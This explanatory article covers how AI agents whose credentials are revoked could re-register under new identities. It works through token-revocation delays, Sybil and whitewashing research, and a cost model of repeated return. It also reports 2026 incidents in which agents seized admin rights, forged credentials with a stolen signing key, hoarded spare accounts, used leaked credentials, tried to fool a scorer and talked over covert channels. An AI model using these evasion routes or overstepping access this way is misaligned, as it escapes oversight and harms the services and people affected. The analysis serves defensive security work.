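# Sybil re-registration: how a revoked AI agent could return under a new identity

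## What does revoking an AI agent's credentials stop, and what does it leave running?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions on its own, such as signing in to services, sending messages or making payments, rather than only answering its user in text. An agent works through other people's systems, so those people can cut it off by withdrawing the permissions it uses. Security engineers call this revocation. The agent can return if it, or whoever runs it, obtains new permissions under an identity that nobody connects with the old one. This is called re-registration.

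In an invented example, a small online shop runs an agent that answers customers, maintains the shop's website and pays suppliers. The agent holds an email account, an account on a code-hosting site, a key for rented cloud computers and a payment card. Each of these is a credential, meaning whatever a service checks before letting an agent act. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, defines credentials more simply as the passwords and digital keys that permit a program to use an account or service. The issuer of a credential is the body that gives it out and can withdraw it. Here the issuers are the mail provider, the code host, the cloud company and the bank. The shop is the agent's principal, meaning the organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it.

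Suppose the agent begins sending customers false invoices. The shop can switch the program off if it still controls the computer running it. The mail provider and the bank can only declare the credentials they issued invalid, so that services that check those credentials refuse them.

### How a revocation reaches a service

Agents typically sign in once and receive a token rather than sending a password with every request. A token is a string of characters that represents a permission and usually expires after a set time. Under OAuth, the standard that agent developers have largely settled on, the agent shows services a short-lived access token and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get the next access token.

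*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how to cancel access tokens and refresh tokens. The program holding a token can ask the issuer to cancel it, or the issuer can act unprompted, which is what matters when the program is misbehaving. The issuer immediately marks the token invalid in its own records. If it was a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant of permission. But the services where the agent uses its tokens run on other machines, often at other companies, and the standard notes that the change may reach some of them before others.

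A service can check for revocation by live query, sending each token it receives to the issuer, which replies whether the token is still valid. A revocation then takes effect at the next request. China's agent-identity system checks revocation at every call. Each check adds a network trip, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that delegate work to one another, cites this delay as a drawback. The issuer also sees where every token is used.

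A published list avoids both problems. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a draft internet standard close to publication, assigns each token a position in a long row of bits. To revoke a token, the issuer flips its bit. The service downloads the whole row, which may cover millions of tokens, and looks up one position, so the issuer cannot tell which token the service was checking. The service typically keeps its copy for a period that the issuer recommends, and a token revoked after the download still looks valid until the service fetches a new copy.

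Many services accept a token without checking whether it has been revoked. They check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time written in the token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (ERNW, 2026) describes this as normal for services that accept tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. These services do not contact the issuer again after it has issued the token. A revoked agent therefore keeps its access until its current token expires, and revocation only stops it from getting a new one.

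### How long the gap lasts

Suppose the shop's agent gets a 60-minute token at noon and the issuer revokes its access at 12:05. A service that never re-checks the token will accept it until 1:00, 55 minutes after the revocation. If revocations happen at random moments in a token's life, tokens will keep working for an average of 30 minutes after they are revoked.

An agent's access can realistically continue for an hour after its credentials are revoked. Microsoft issues access tokens for one hour by default, and it warns that Azure DevOps, its code-hosting and project service, may take up to an hour to respond when a user's account is deleted. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, but they made its products less reliable without removing the risk. The token issuer now alerts participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. These alerts usually take effect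 in near real time but can take up to 15 minutes. In sessions that use them, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on the alerts instead of expiry to end access, which seems sound as long as the alerts arrive.

Other issuers' figures range from seconds to more than a day. Temporary credentials at Amazon's cloud business last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, and according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, customers must also change the underlying permissions to stop a compromised credential from working. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) ran ten trials, each time creating a key, deleting it, and sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The deleted keys worked for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The decline was erratic, and a minute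 after deletion, 79% of requests got through in one trial and 5% in another. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working in about a minute, and keys for service accounts in about five seconds, so the long delay is due to the type of key and not Google's size. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026.

Fairly simple designs can enforce a revocation within a few seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a checkpoint between agents and cloud systems that checks for new revocations every five seconds. It began refusing requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and 5.2 seconds at worst.

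An AI agent can do far more than a person in the time before a revocation takes effect. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) measures this exposure by multiplying the agent's speed by the token's remaining life. In a 60-second window, a person clicking once a second can take 60 actions, while an agent making 100 calls a second can make 6,000. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent still made 500 calls when the revocation was broadcast immediately to every service, with only five seconds of network delay. Parakhin proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of uses. With a limit of 50, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more calls however fast it runs, but in normal service an agent must go back to the issuer after every 50 calls.

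The delay before a revocation takes effect can allow re-registration as well as damage. Leon cites earlier research on Amazon's cloud in which four seconds was long enough to use a deleted key to create new credentials.

### Work that the agent has already handed on

An agent's authority also spreads when it starts jobs on other machines, leaves messages in queues and passes some of its permissions to helper agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that looks complete locally because the task has acknowledged the cancellation, the issuer has revoked the token and the program has exited. But a queue elsewhere had already accepted a message, and a remote worker still completes the action. In the paper's small simulated test, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority at its source stopped an action that the agent had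 scheduled earlier, but blocking the action at the point where it would take effect did.

A revocation notice can also fail to reach the gateways that must enforce it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system of eight gateways, checkpoints through which an agent's calls reach files and a database. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways. When the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery, but 112 of the revoked agent's 225 calls went through. About half the calls succeeded because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so the proportion doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice. In another run, a live agent chose its own next steps. With the link cut, it made 344 calls and 145 changes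 after the revocation; with the link working, the gateways refused all 31 of its calls.

An agent can pass permissions to helper agents, which lengthens the chain of credentials to revoke. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, as calling revocation "largely unsolved" where agents pass on narrowed permissions without contacting the issuer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of helper agents. The scheme doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but services would still have to check whether a credential had been revoked.

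### An issuer's revocation and a single service's ban

The shop's code host and cloud company might both let the agent sign in through its email account. The mail provider is then the issuer for all three accounts and can close them with one revocation, subject to the delays above. If the code host instead bans the agent for breaking the host's rules, the agent loses its code-hosting account, but its email, cloud key and card still work. The code host may never tell the other companies why it acted.

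Revoking a credential affects only the systems that rely on it, and in current practice credentials often don't match individual agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities of their own. Revoking a shared key stops every program that uses it, which gives an administrator reason to hesitate. It also leaves no record tied to the one agent that caused the trouble.

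South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that when someone has taken over an agent, revoking its current credentials is not enough. The organisation should also delete the identity behind them from every connected system, since an identity left in place can receive new credentials. This is routine good practice inside one company but harder on the open internet. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has relied on a registration method that lets any program sign itself up and receive credentials with no link to a developer, company or other accountable party. South calls this a critical security flaw. If an identity of this kind is deleted, its owner can get another by registering again.

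### What is left afterwards

Revocation changes the records of issuers and services but does not affect the program itself. The agent's model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has a copy can run it in many places at once. Otsuka and colleagues treat credentials as part of one particular deployment of a model, and say its owner can replace or share them while the model stays the same. If the shop rents its model from an AI company over the internet, that company can also close the shop's account, but if the shop downloaded an openly published model, no such account exists.

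The computer the agent runs on may also stay on, because cancelling the cloud key prevents new orders but doesn't shut down a machine already rented. The agent's memory remains on disk, including its notes, customer lists and any saved passwords. Money that the bank cannot reach, such as prepaid credit with another company, is still available too. Accounts that the agent or the shop opened earlier under other names remain valid, because no issuer has connected them with the offence. If the shop's owner wanted the false invoices sent, the owner presumably still wants to send them.

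Stopping the computation takes a different kind of control. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a closed environment, where deleting the environment leaves a frozen agent unable to resume. Only whoever runs that environment can do this. Revocation has the advantage of working from outside, on records the agent does not hold. *The Law of Stop* argues that a reliable stop must rest on controls that an agent cannot alter, disable or get around. An issuer's records can meet the first two conditions, but an agent can get around them by re-registering.

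### One identity after another

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants. The name dates from about 2002 and comes from a book about a woman with dissociative identity disorder. The actor usually holds all the identities at once, because a thousand accounts can swing a vote or a product's ratings. Whitewashing is a related tactic that needs only one account at a time, since the actor drops an identity with a bad record and starts again with a clean one. Sybil re-registration is whitewashing by an AI agent whose credentials have been revoked.

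The two tactics require different defences. A rule of one active account per person works against someone running a thousand accounts at once. It doesn't stop someone whose last account closed yesterday from opening another, unless the service keeps records of closed accounts and can tell that one belonged to the same person. An actor can also combine the tactics by creating many spare accounts and using them one at a time.

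It also matters who re-registers the agent. Often the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, will open a new account and install the same program behind it, and the model need not play any part in that decision. Operators have money and documents to help them re-register, but they also have legal names, bank accounts and something to lose.

An agent could also return on its own initiative to finish its task. For example, the shop asks for a website update by Friday, the code host suspends the agent's account on Thursday, and the agent opens another because the job requires one. In this case there is a responsible party, which might stop the agent if it knew about the new account. The incidents of July 2026 are relevant to how readily agents work around restrictions in this way.

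An agent may also have no operator in control. Operators can lose control through a simple deception. *The Law of Stop* records an agent that gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A human was still giving the orders in that incident. When no human is, there is no one to fine or contact, and refusing access is one of the few measures left. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containing such a system from neutralising it. According to the paper, recovery can begin once the system is contained, but it is much easier once the system is gone, and a system that survives in disconnected equipment would probably not reveal itself. Revoking credentials can only help with containment, because the weights and the machines that run them are still there.

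## Why does a ban fail when new identities are cheap?

A ban applies to an identity, which the actor behind it can abandon. When the code host closes the shop's account, it keeps a record of a name, an email address and perhaps a card number. If the shop can replace all three for less than a new account is worth to it, the ban achieves little. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame such failures on disposable identities rather than on anonymity. By the same reasoning, a service could ban people effectively without knowing who they are, as long as they can't replace their identities.

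### Telling strangers apart without an authority

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many people's computers share work or storage without a central company. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five machines so that the file survives if one fails. If a single machine poses as all five, every copy is on the same disk, and the file is lost if that disk fails.

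Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual machine or actor, from an identity, the name it presents to others. A computer dealing with strangers sees only identities. It can check whether two identities belong to different entities by asking a trusted agency, testing them itself, or relying on identities it has already accepted. Douceur examines what the last two methods can achieve without the agency. He favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that attackers cannot break the encryption.

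To show that two identities belong to different entities, a test has to require something that one entity could not do for both at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of data. Suppose the time limit is one minute because the weakest honest computer needs that long to solve the puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 participants. A harder puzzle would reduce this number, but the weakest honest computers could no longer solve it in time.

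The test also fails unless every identity takes it at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzle under one name after another, without limit. This result matters most for re-registration because real services admit newcomers one by one over many years, so a banned actor never needs more resources than a single account requires. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, which forces each identity to keep its disk space occupied. This exposes an actor that holds many identities at once, but an actor that abandons each banned identity gets the space back.

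Having existing identities vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If the system accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can vouch for any number of others. Even the weakest attacker can get many identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, it can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 accepted identities.

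Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can keep identities distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each new identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty ones. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

The authority in Douceur's argument has to confirm that each identity belongs to a different entity. Most services that AI agents use are run by a company, but a mail provider that gives free accounts to anyone doesn't confirm this. A service can also depend on an outside authority without its operators noticing. One of Douceur's examples is a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much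 of that protection. A code host that asks for a phone number similarly depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

### How free names make newcomers suspect

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how cooperation changes when people can change their names for free. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each period. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A fixed share of players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

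When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to keep everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with players in good standing, and cheat anyone who broke the rule last time. A player who breaks the rule gains an extra 1 now but loses 2 in the next period. When players can change names freely, a player can avoid this punishment by cheating, taking a new name and receiving the cooperation due to a newcomer.

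The group could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this deters cheating even when new names are free, because no one gains by ending cooperation. But a single mistake or malicious player would end it for everyone, and Friedman and Resnick find it hard to imagine that nobody would cause this for fun.

A more robust solution is to treat newcomers worse at first. For one period, newcomers cooperate even though established players often cheat them, and then they count as established themselves. A player who cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this period again. If 10% of players leave each period, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to make returning unprofitable. The group then loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation, or about 11% if 20% of players leave each period.

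Friedman and Resnick prove that when the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which established players cheat newcomers. An established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating once, or players will cheat and start again under a new name. This arrangement creates that difference with the smallest total loss, because the established player gains half of what the newcomer loses.

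Honest newcomers therefore face distrust, because anyone new could be an old offender. On eBay, some sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but shipped to established buyers immediately. The paper also describes a supposed 15-year-old who deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

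The losses of 5% and 11% depend on cheating being only modestly profitable. In the version with 10% turnover, one period of dues can lower a returning player's payoff by about 1.7 at most. If a single theft brought in 50, newcomers would have to accept bad treatment for much longer, and many honest ones would presumably not join.

### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks faced this problem early, because users could download from others, give nothing back and return under a new name. Feldman, Lai and colleagues simulated such a network in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2004). In the standard set-up, a third of the users always shared files, a third never did, and a third decided whether to share based on how much the other user had contributed. Users tended to switch to whichever strategy was scoring best. In the whitewashing tests, the users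 who never shared took a new name after every transaction.

Cooperation failed completely when the users who judged others by their contributions always helped strangers. Always refusing strangers worked if everyone could see a shared record of past behaviour. It failed when users knew only their own dealings, because two well-meaning users would refuse each other at their first meeting and then hold the refusal against each other.

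The researchers preferred a policy of helping strangers about as often as recent strangers had helped others. When users shared a record, this policy performed as well as refusing strangers until about 10% of users were leaving after every transaction. It did much better than refusing when users had only their own records. It didn't require an entry fee or a central authority to issue identities.

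However, this policy offers little protection against a single banned AI agent, because it treats newcomers according to their average behavior. On a service with millions of honest registrations, one returning agent barely changes that average, so users would treat it as generously as any other newcomer. The policy was designed to keep the network cooperating overall, and it can do that while still admitting one dangerous participant.

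A system can often penalize all newcomers without performing much worse. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) found that such a penalty significantly reduced performance only when turnover was high, which fits Friedman and Resnick's result. Turnover could be very high among AI agents if operators create a new one for each job. Almost every agent would then be a newcomer and face the penalty.

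An actor can also earn a good reputation and exploit it later. In the 2004 simulation, a long memory made this easier. Cooperation held for about 600 rounds, until one trusted user began to cheat. Others copied the successful strategy, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Giving more weight to recent behaviour prevented the collapse. A year of good behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what an identity's holder will do next, especially if the holder has been saving the identity to misuse later.

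Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that classic methods of calculating reputation assume fairly stable identities. They add that an AI agent's code can be replaced while its identity stays the same, so a good record may describe a program no longer running.

### Entry fees and once-only names

Friedman and Resnick examine two remedies besides distrusting newcomers: charging for each name, and issuing names that a person can obtain only once. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, lists two similar remedies, irreplaceable names and a penalty for all newcomers.

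An entry fee charges newcomers their dues explicitly, so established players no longer need to cheat them. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new identity has to pay the fee again. A fee is also less wasteful than a deliberately slow registration process, because someone receives the money, while the time spent registering is lost.

An entry fee is hard to set because money matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a given sum matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. Players stay for ten periods on average, so honest participation is worth about 10 to each of them, and cheating once brings an extra 1. To cancel that gain for a wealthy player, the fee has to be about 111, measured by its value to a poor player. Poor players would then stay out, since participating is worth only 10 to them. A fee below 10 would let them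 in, but a wealthy cheat would lose less than 0.1 by paying it. The best compromise will often exclude some honest people and still fail to deter the richest offenders.

An alternative is a deposit that honest participants eventually get back and offenders forfeit. This requires someone to decide who has misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because internet users often distrusted central authorities. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because credential issuers already decide when to revoke an agent's credential.

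The other remedy uses what Friedman and Resnick call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such name for each "arena", a defined area of activity such as a group of forums. People can still use ordinary names, but other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Using a once-only name therefore commits a person to keeping their record, and in the model everyone chooses to use one. Players cooperate fully again, apart from occasional mistakes, and poor players aren't excluded. The names need not reveal who anyone is, because the intermediary can certify a name without seeing it.

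An earlier version of the paper, Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), discusses two weaknesses. A person could collect several once-only names by using other people's real identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI agents. The intermediary also has to decide whether an arena should cover, for example, eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (collectable soft toys), all of eBay, or every auction site. In a wider arena, a bad record affects its owner in more places, but it is also easier to connect activities that people would prefer to keep separate.

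### A small model of repeated return

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. An agent registers, works until the issuer revokes its credential, registers again, and so on. Let *t* be the time from registration to the next revocation, *r* the time needed to get a new credential, *c* the cost of that credential, and *g* the gain per hour of access.

Returning is profitable if *gt* is greater than *c*, where *g* is what the agent earns per hour, *t* is how many hours it lasts before revocation, and *c* is the cost of returning. If the agent earns its operator $20 an hour and lasts two hours before each revocation, a new credential is worth buying at any price below $40. If the issuer revokes the credential after ten minutes, that limit falls to about $3.

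The agent's active share, the fraction of time it holds a working credential, is *t*/(*t* + *r*), where *t* is how long it keeps each credential before revocation and *r* is how long it takes to obtain a new one. If *t* is two hours and *r* is ten minutes, the active share is 92%, so revocation does little more than interrupt the agent. If *r* is 48 hours instead, the share falls to 4%.

A delay also reduces hourly profit. If each credential costs $5, the operator makes $35 per cycle, or about $16 an hour with the ten-minute registration and 70 cents an hour with the 48-hour one. Every return is still profitable, but an operator who could earn more doing something else might give up.

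These figures assume that access ends at the moment of revocation. Revocation can take up to an hour to take effect, so an agent that registers again in ten minutes may have its new credential before the old one stops working, in which case its active share is 100%.

Spare identities have the same effect, because an agent that registered several in advance can switch to the next one immediately, so *r* is close to zero. A waiting period doesn't prevent this if the actor can start many registrations at once. An agent that uses up a credential every two hours and waits 48 hours for each new one could keep 24 applications in progress and, after the first two days, never be without access. Limiting each actor to one pending application would bring the active share back to about 4%, but the issuer would have to know which applications came from the same actor.

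If an actor can never obtain more than *N* identities, and each lasts for time *t*, its total active time is at most *Nt*. Three identities lasting two hours each give it six hours, no matter how much it pays or how long it waits. An agent can raise this limit by behaving well or hiding its misconduct, since either can increase *t*.

Active time is also an imperfect measure of harm, because an agent can send a payment to the wrong account in one call. An active share of 4% might be acceptable for an agent that posts spam, but not for one that breaks into other companies' computers.

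### Deterrence and incapacitation

Defences against re-registration can change three things in this model: the price of a new credential, the delay before it works, and the cap on how many an actor can ever have. A higher price works mainly by deterrence, making a return unattractive. Delays and caps can also incapacitate the actor, limiting what it can do even if it is not deterred.

Deterrence only works on an actor that weighs costs against gains. An operator sending false invoices for profit probably does. Friedman and Resnick's malicious players, who enjoy seeing others suffer, may return even at a loss. Dues keep the other players in their model honest but don't reform the malicious ones. An agent trying to finish a task by Friday would pay the fee with its principal's money and may treat it as one more expense of the job. If no human controls the agent, the fee may have nobody to deter.

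Charging for credentials can still stop such an agent by using up its money. An agent with $100 and no income can buy 20 credentials at $5 each, which gives it 40 hours of access at two hours per credential. This resembles Douceur's result that an attacker can present as many identities as its resources will cover. The limit disappears if the agent earns more from each credential than the next one costs.

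The table shows which of the three levers each defence uses.

| Defence | Lever | Effect on a returning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Price | Raises *c* for every registration, including honest ones |
| Deposit | Price | Raises *c* mainly for those who forfeit it |
| Phone, card or document check | Price | Raises *c* by the cost of another number, card or document |
| Computing puzzle | Price, with a short delay | Uses computing time, which is free again for the next attempt |
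| Restricted rights for newcomers | Price and delay | Lowers *g* at first and postpones full access |
| Waiting period | Delay | Raises *r*, unless the actor has spares or applies many times at once |
| Recognising a banned agent | Price and delay | Adds failed attempts to *c* and *r*, and shortens *t* if recognition comes after registration |
| One identifier per person | Cap | Limits *N* to the number of people whose identities the actor can use |
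| Registration through a vetted principal | Cap and price | Limits *N* if the issuer restricts each principal, and exposes the principal to penalties |

An issuer can charge a fee or impose a waiting period without knowing who is applying, but to enforce a cap it must recognise when two applications come from the same person or company. That again requires the authority in Douceur's argument.

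## Have AI agents tried to return after being cut off?

AI agents have regained access after being cut off, though mostly without registering again. Two incidents from July 2026 have detailed public accounts, but neither account includes an agent having its access revoked and then registering again under an unconnected identity. Agents at OpenAI regained access through software flaws and other people's credentials. In a British government test, an agent used several false identities to get its code accepted, but it only considered taking a new one to escape a bad record.

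### OpenAI's agents after the revocation of 5 July

In mid-2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents ran in closed environments without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and the package store was one of the few systems they could reach. They also used it to leave one another messages.

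On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the store and created two administrator accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. The next day responders found an unauthorised account, shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials. They then switched to a newly built store, withdrew a credential that many agents had shared, and blocked the flaw that had let agents gain administrator rights.

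OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, a little over two days after the revocation, an agent reached an outside website. By that afternoon, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. On 9 July, the store issued them anonymous access tokens valid for a year, which they tried and failed to use to gain administrator rights. On 13 July, they forged an administrator credential, which the store accepted.

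The anonymous tokens are the closest thing to re-registration in this incident. They were new credentials that named no holder, and they came four days after a revocation. But the agents holding them were new runs that OpenAI had launched, not the runs it had cut off. There were at least tens of thousands of these new runs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

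The new runs used the same model as the old ones. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the activity during the weeks when agents had an improvised message board and internet access. OpenAI reports that training had rewarded such improvised channels in rare cases, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of using the store this way. The revocation and the rebuild cleared the store's records but did not change the model's weights.

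OpenAI also put the agents back to work itself. It restarted the same kind of test, which still included impossible tasks, next to a store that had other undiscovered flaws. The episode is therefore stronger evidence of how hard it is to close every route than of how determined an agent is to return.

### Other people's accounts at Hugging Face

Once online, the agents went to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, because they suspected it held material about their test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. On either account, they were trying to get a passing mark rather than to keep themselves running.

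On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. METR reports that agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts that day. The site turned some agents away as bots, and OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of these attempts succeed.

The episode is weak evidence that Hugging Face's registration process can keep agents out, because agents that already had 14 working logins had little reason to keep trying to register. It does show that blocking new registrations protects a service poorly when its existing users' credentials are publicly available.

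The message board made these credentials more useful because a credential found by one agent was available to all the others within minutes or hours. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the model of repeated return, sharing credentials this way brings the time needed to replace a lost one close to zero, as long as the board holds another that works. The number of exposed credentials, rather than the number of accounts each agent can register, then limits how many times agents can return.

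METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Some agents recruited volunteers for this, choosing those with little of their working budget left. Revoking one agent's access does little to deter a cooperating group whose members accept such losses.

### What the agents did when Hugging Face locked them out

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The company also had the agents removed from a rented machine that they had been using as a base at another provider. The last agent action that Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 UTC that day, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

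METR reports how three of the remaining agents reacted to losing access to Hugging Face or to other systems:

- One noticed that a token for a software repository had expired. Its recorded reasoning raised the possibility of making a new one, but it lacked access to the system it needed and decided to wait.
- Another received an error meaning that a service was unavailable. It took this for maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait until the service recovered.
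- A third concluded that its Hugging Face credential was invalid and told the message board so.

None of the three opened a new account. The second agent didn't realise that someone had shut it out, which suggests that a vague refusal may sometimes delay a return, because an agent that mistakes a ban for a fault in the service has no reason to adopt a new identity.

Three reactions are little evidence, and the lockout was not a severe test because most agents on the board, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, had stopped more than a day earlier, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them. METR also relied on AI agents to sift roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and warns that these agents made mistakes, so it may have missed other attempts. Still, OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, so the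 lockout seems to have kept the agents out.

The removal held even though Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it had removed. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not say which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked.

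For a week, OpenAI could not have stopped its agents from registering again, because it didn't know that anyone had banned them. It was responsible for the agents and had staff, lawyers and control of the computers throughout. The credentials that Hugging Face revoked belonged to Hugging Face's own users and systems, so they did not link the agents to OpenAI.

### Access left behind for a later model

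The attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store. The material let them recover the store's signing key, the secret an issuer uses to mark credentials as genuine. They forged a new administrator credential and regained control of the store. One of them then created another administrator account.

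OpenAI began stopping the test less than an hour after that account appeared. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

This wasn't a return from a ban, because OpenAI had not yet noticed, and so had not revoked, the access gained on 13 July. It does show two ways a ban on a single identity could fail. First, the 22 accounts were spares of the kind described earlier, so responders who removed one would have left 21 working. Second, an agent with the signing key doesn't have to register at all. It can make a credential whenever it needs one, and services that check only the signature and expiry date will accept it. OpenAI observes that these agents therefore had no need to keep a hidden foothold in the store. Until the issuer replaced the key, revoking the forged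 tokens one by one would not keep such an agent out.

The agents of 19 July also ran on a different model from the agents that stole the key. Definitions of re-registration assume that one actor holds both the old identity and the new one. Here a later agent took over what an earlier one had left, and the two did not need to be the same program or to have run at the same time.

OpenAI ended the episode by acting on the models as well as their credentials. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

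### Why blocked agents kept looking for another way in

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and in the test its agents rarely gave up. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and find the message board. Tasks that had never been solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

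Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around barriers. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site didn't let it set the time. The agent found that its browser had broad permissions on the computer, took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward. OpenAI's later review found that this sort of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

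Such an agent could treat a suspended account as another missing feature. If the task still requires an account, opening a new one is an obvious way to continue, and much simpler than many of the methods these agents tried. This is an inference from related behaviour, since OpenAI's report does not describe a test in which an agent loses its account and can openly register for another.

OpenAI ran these agents with only light instructions and without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. A customer's agent would therefore probably behave like this less often than the July record suggests. But an operator who wants an agent to return can leave such instructions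 out.

### False identities in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models through cyber exercises on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

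AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

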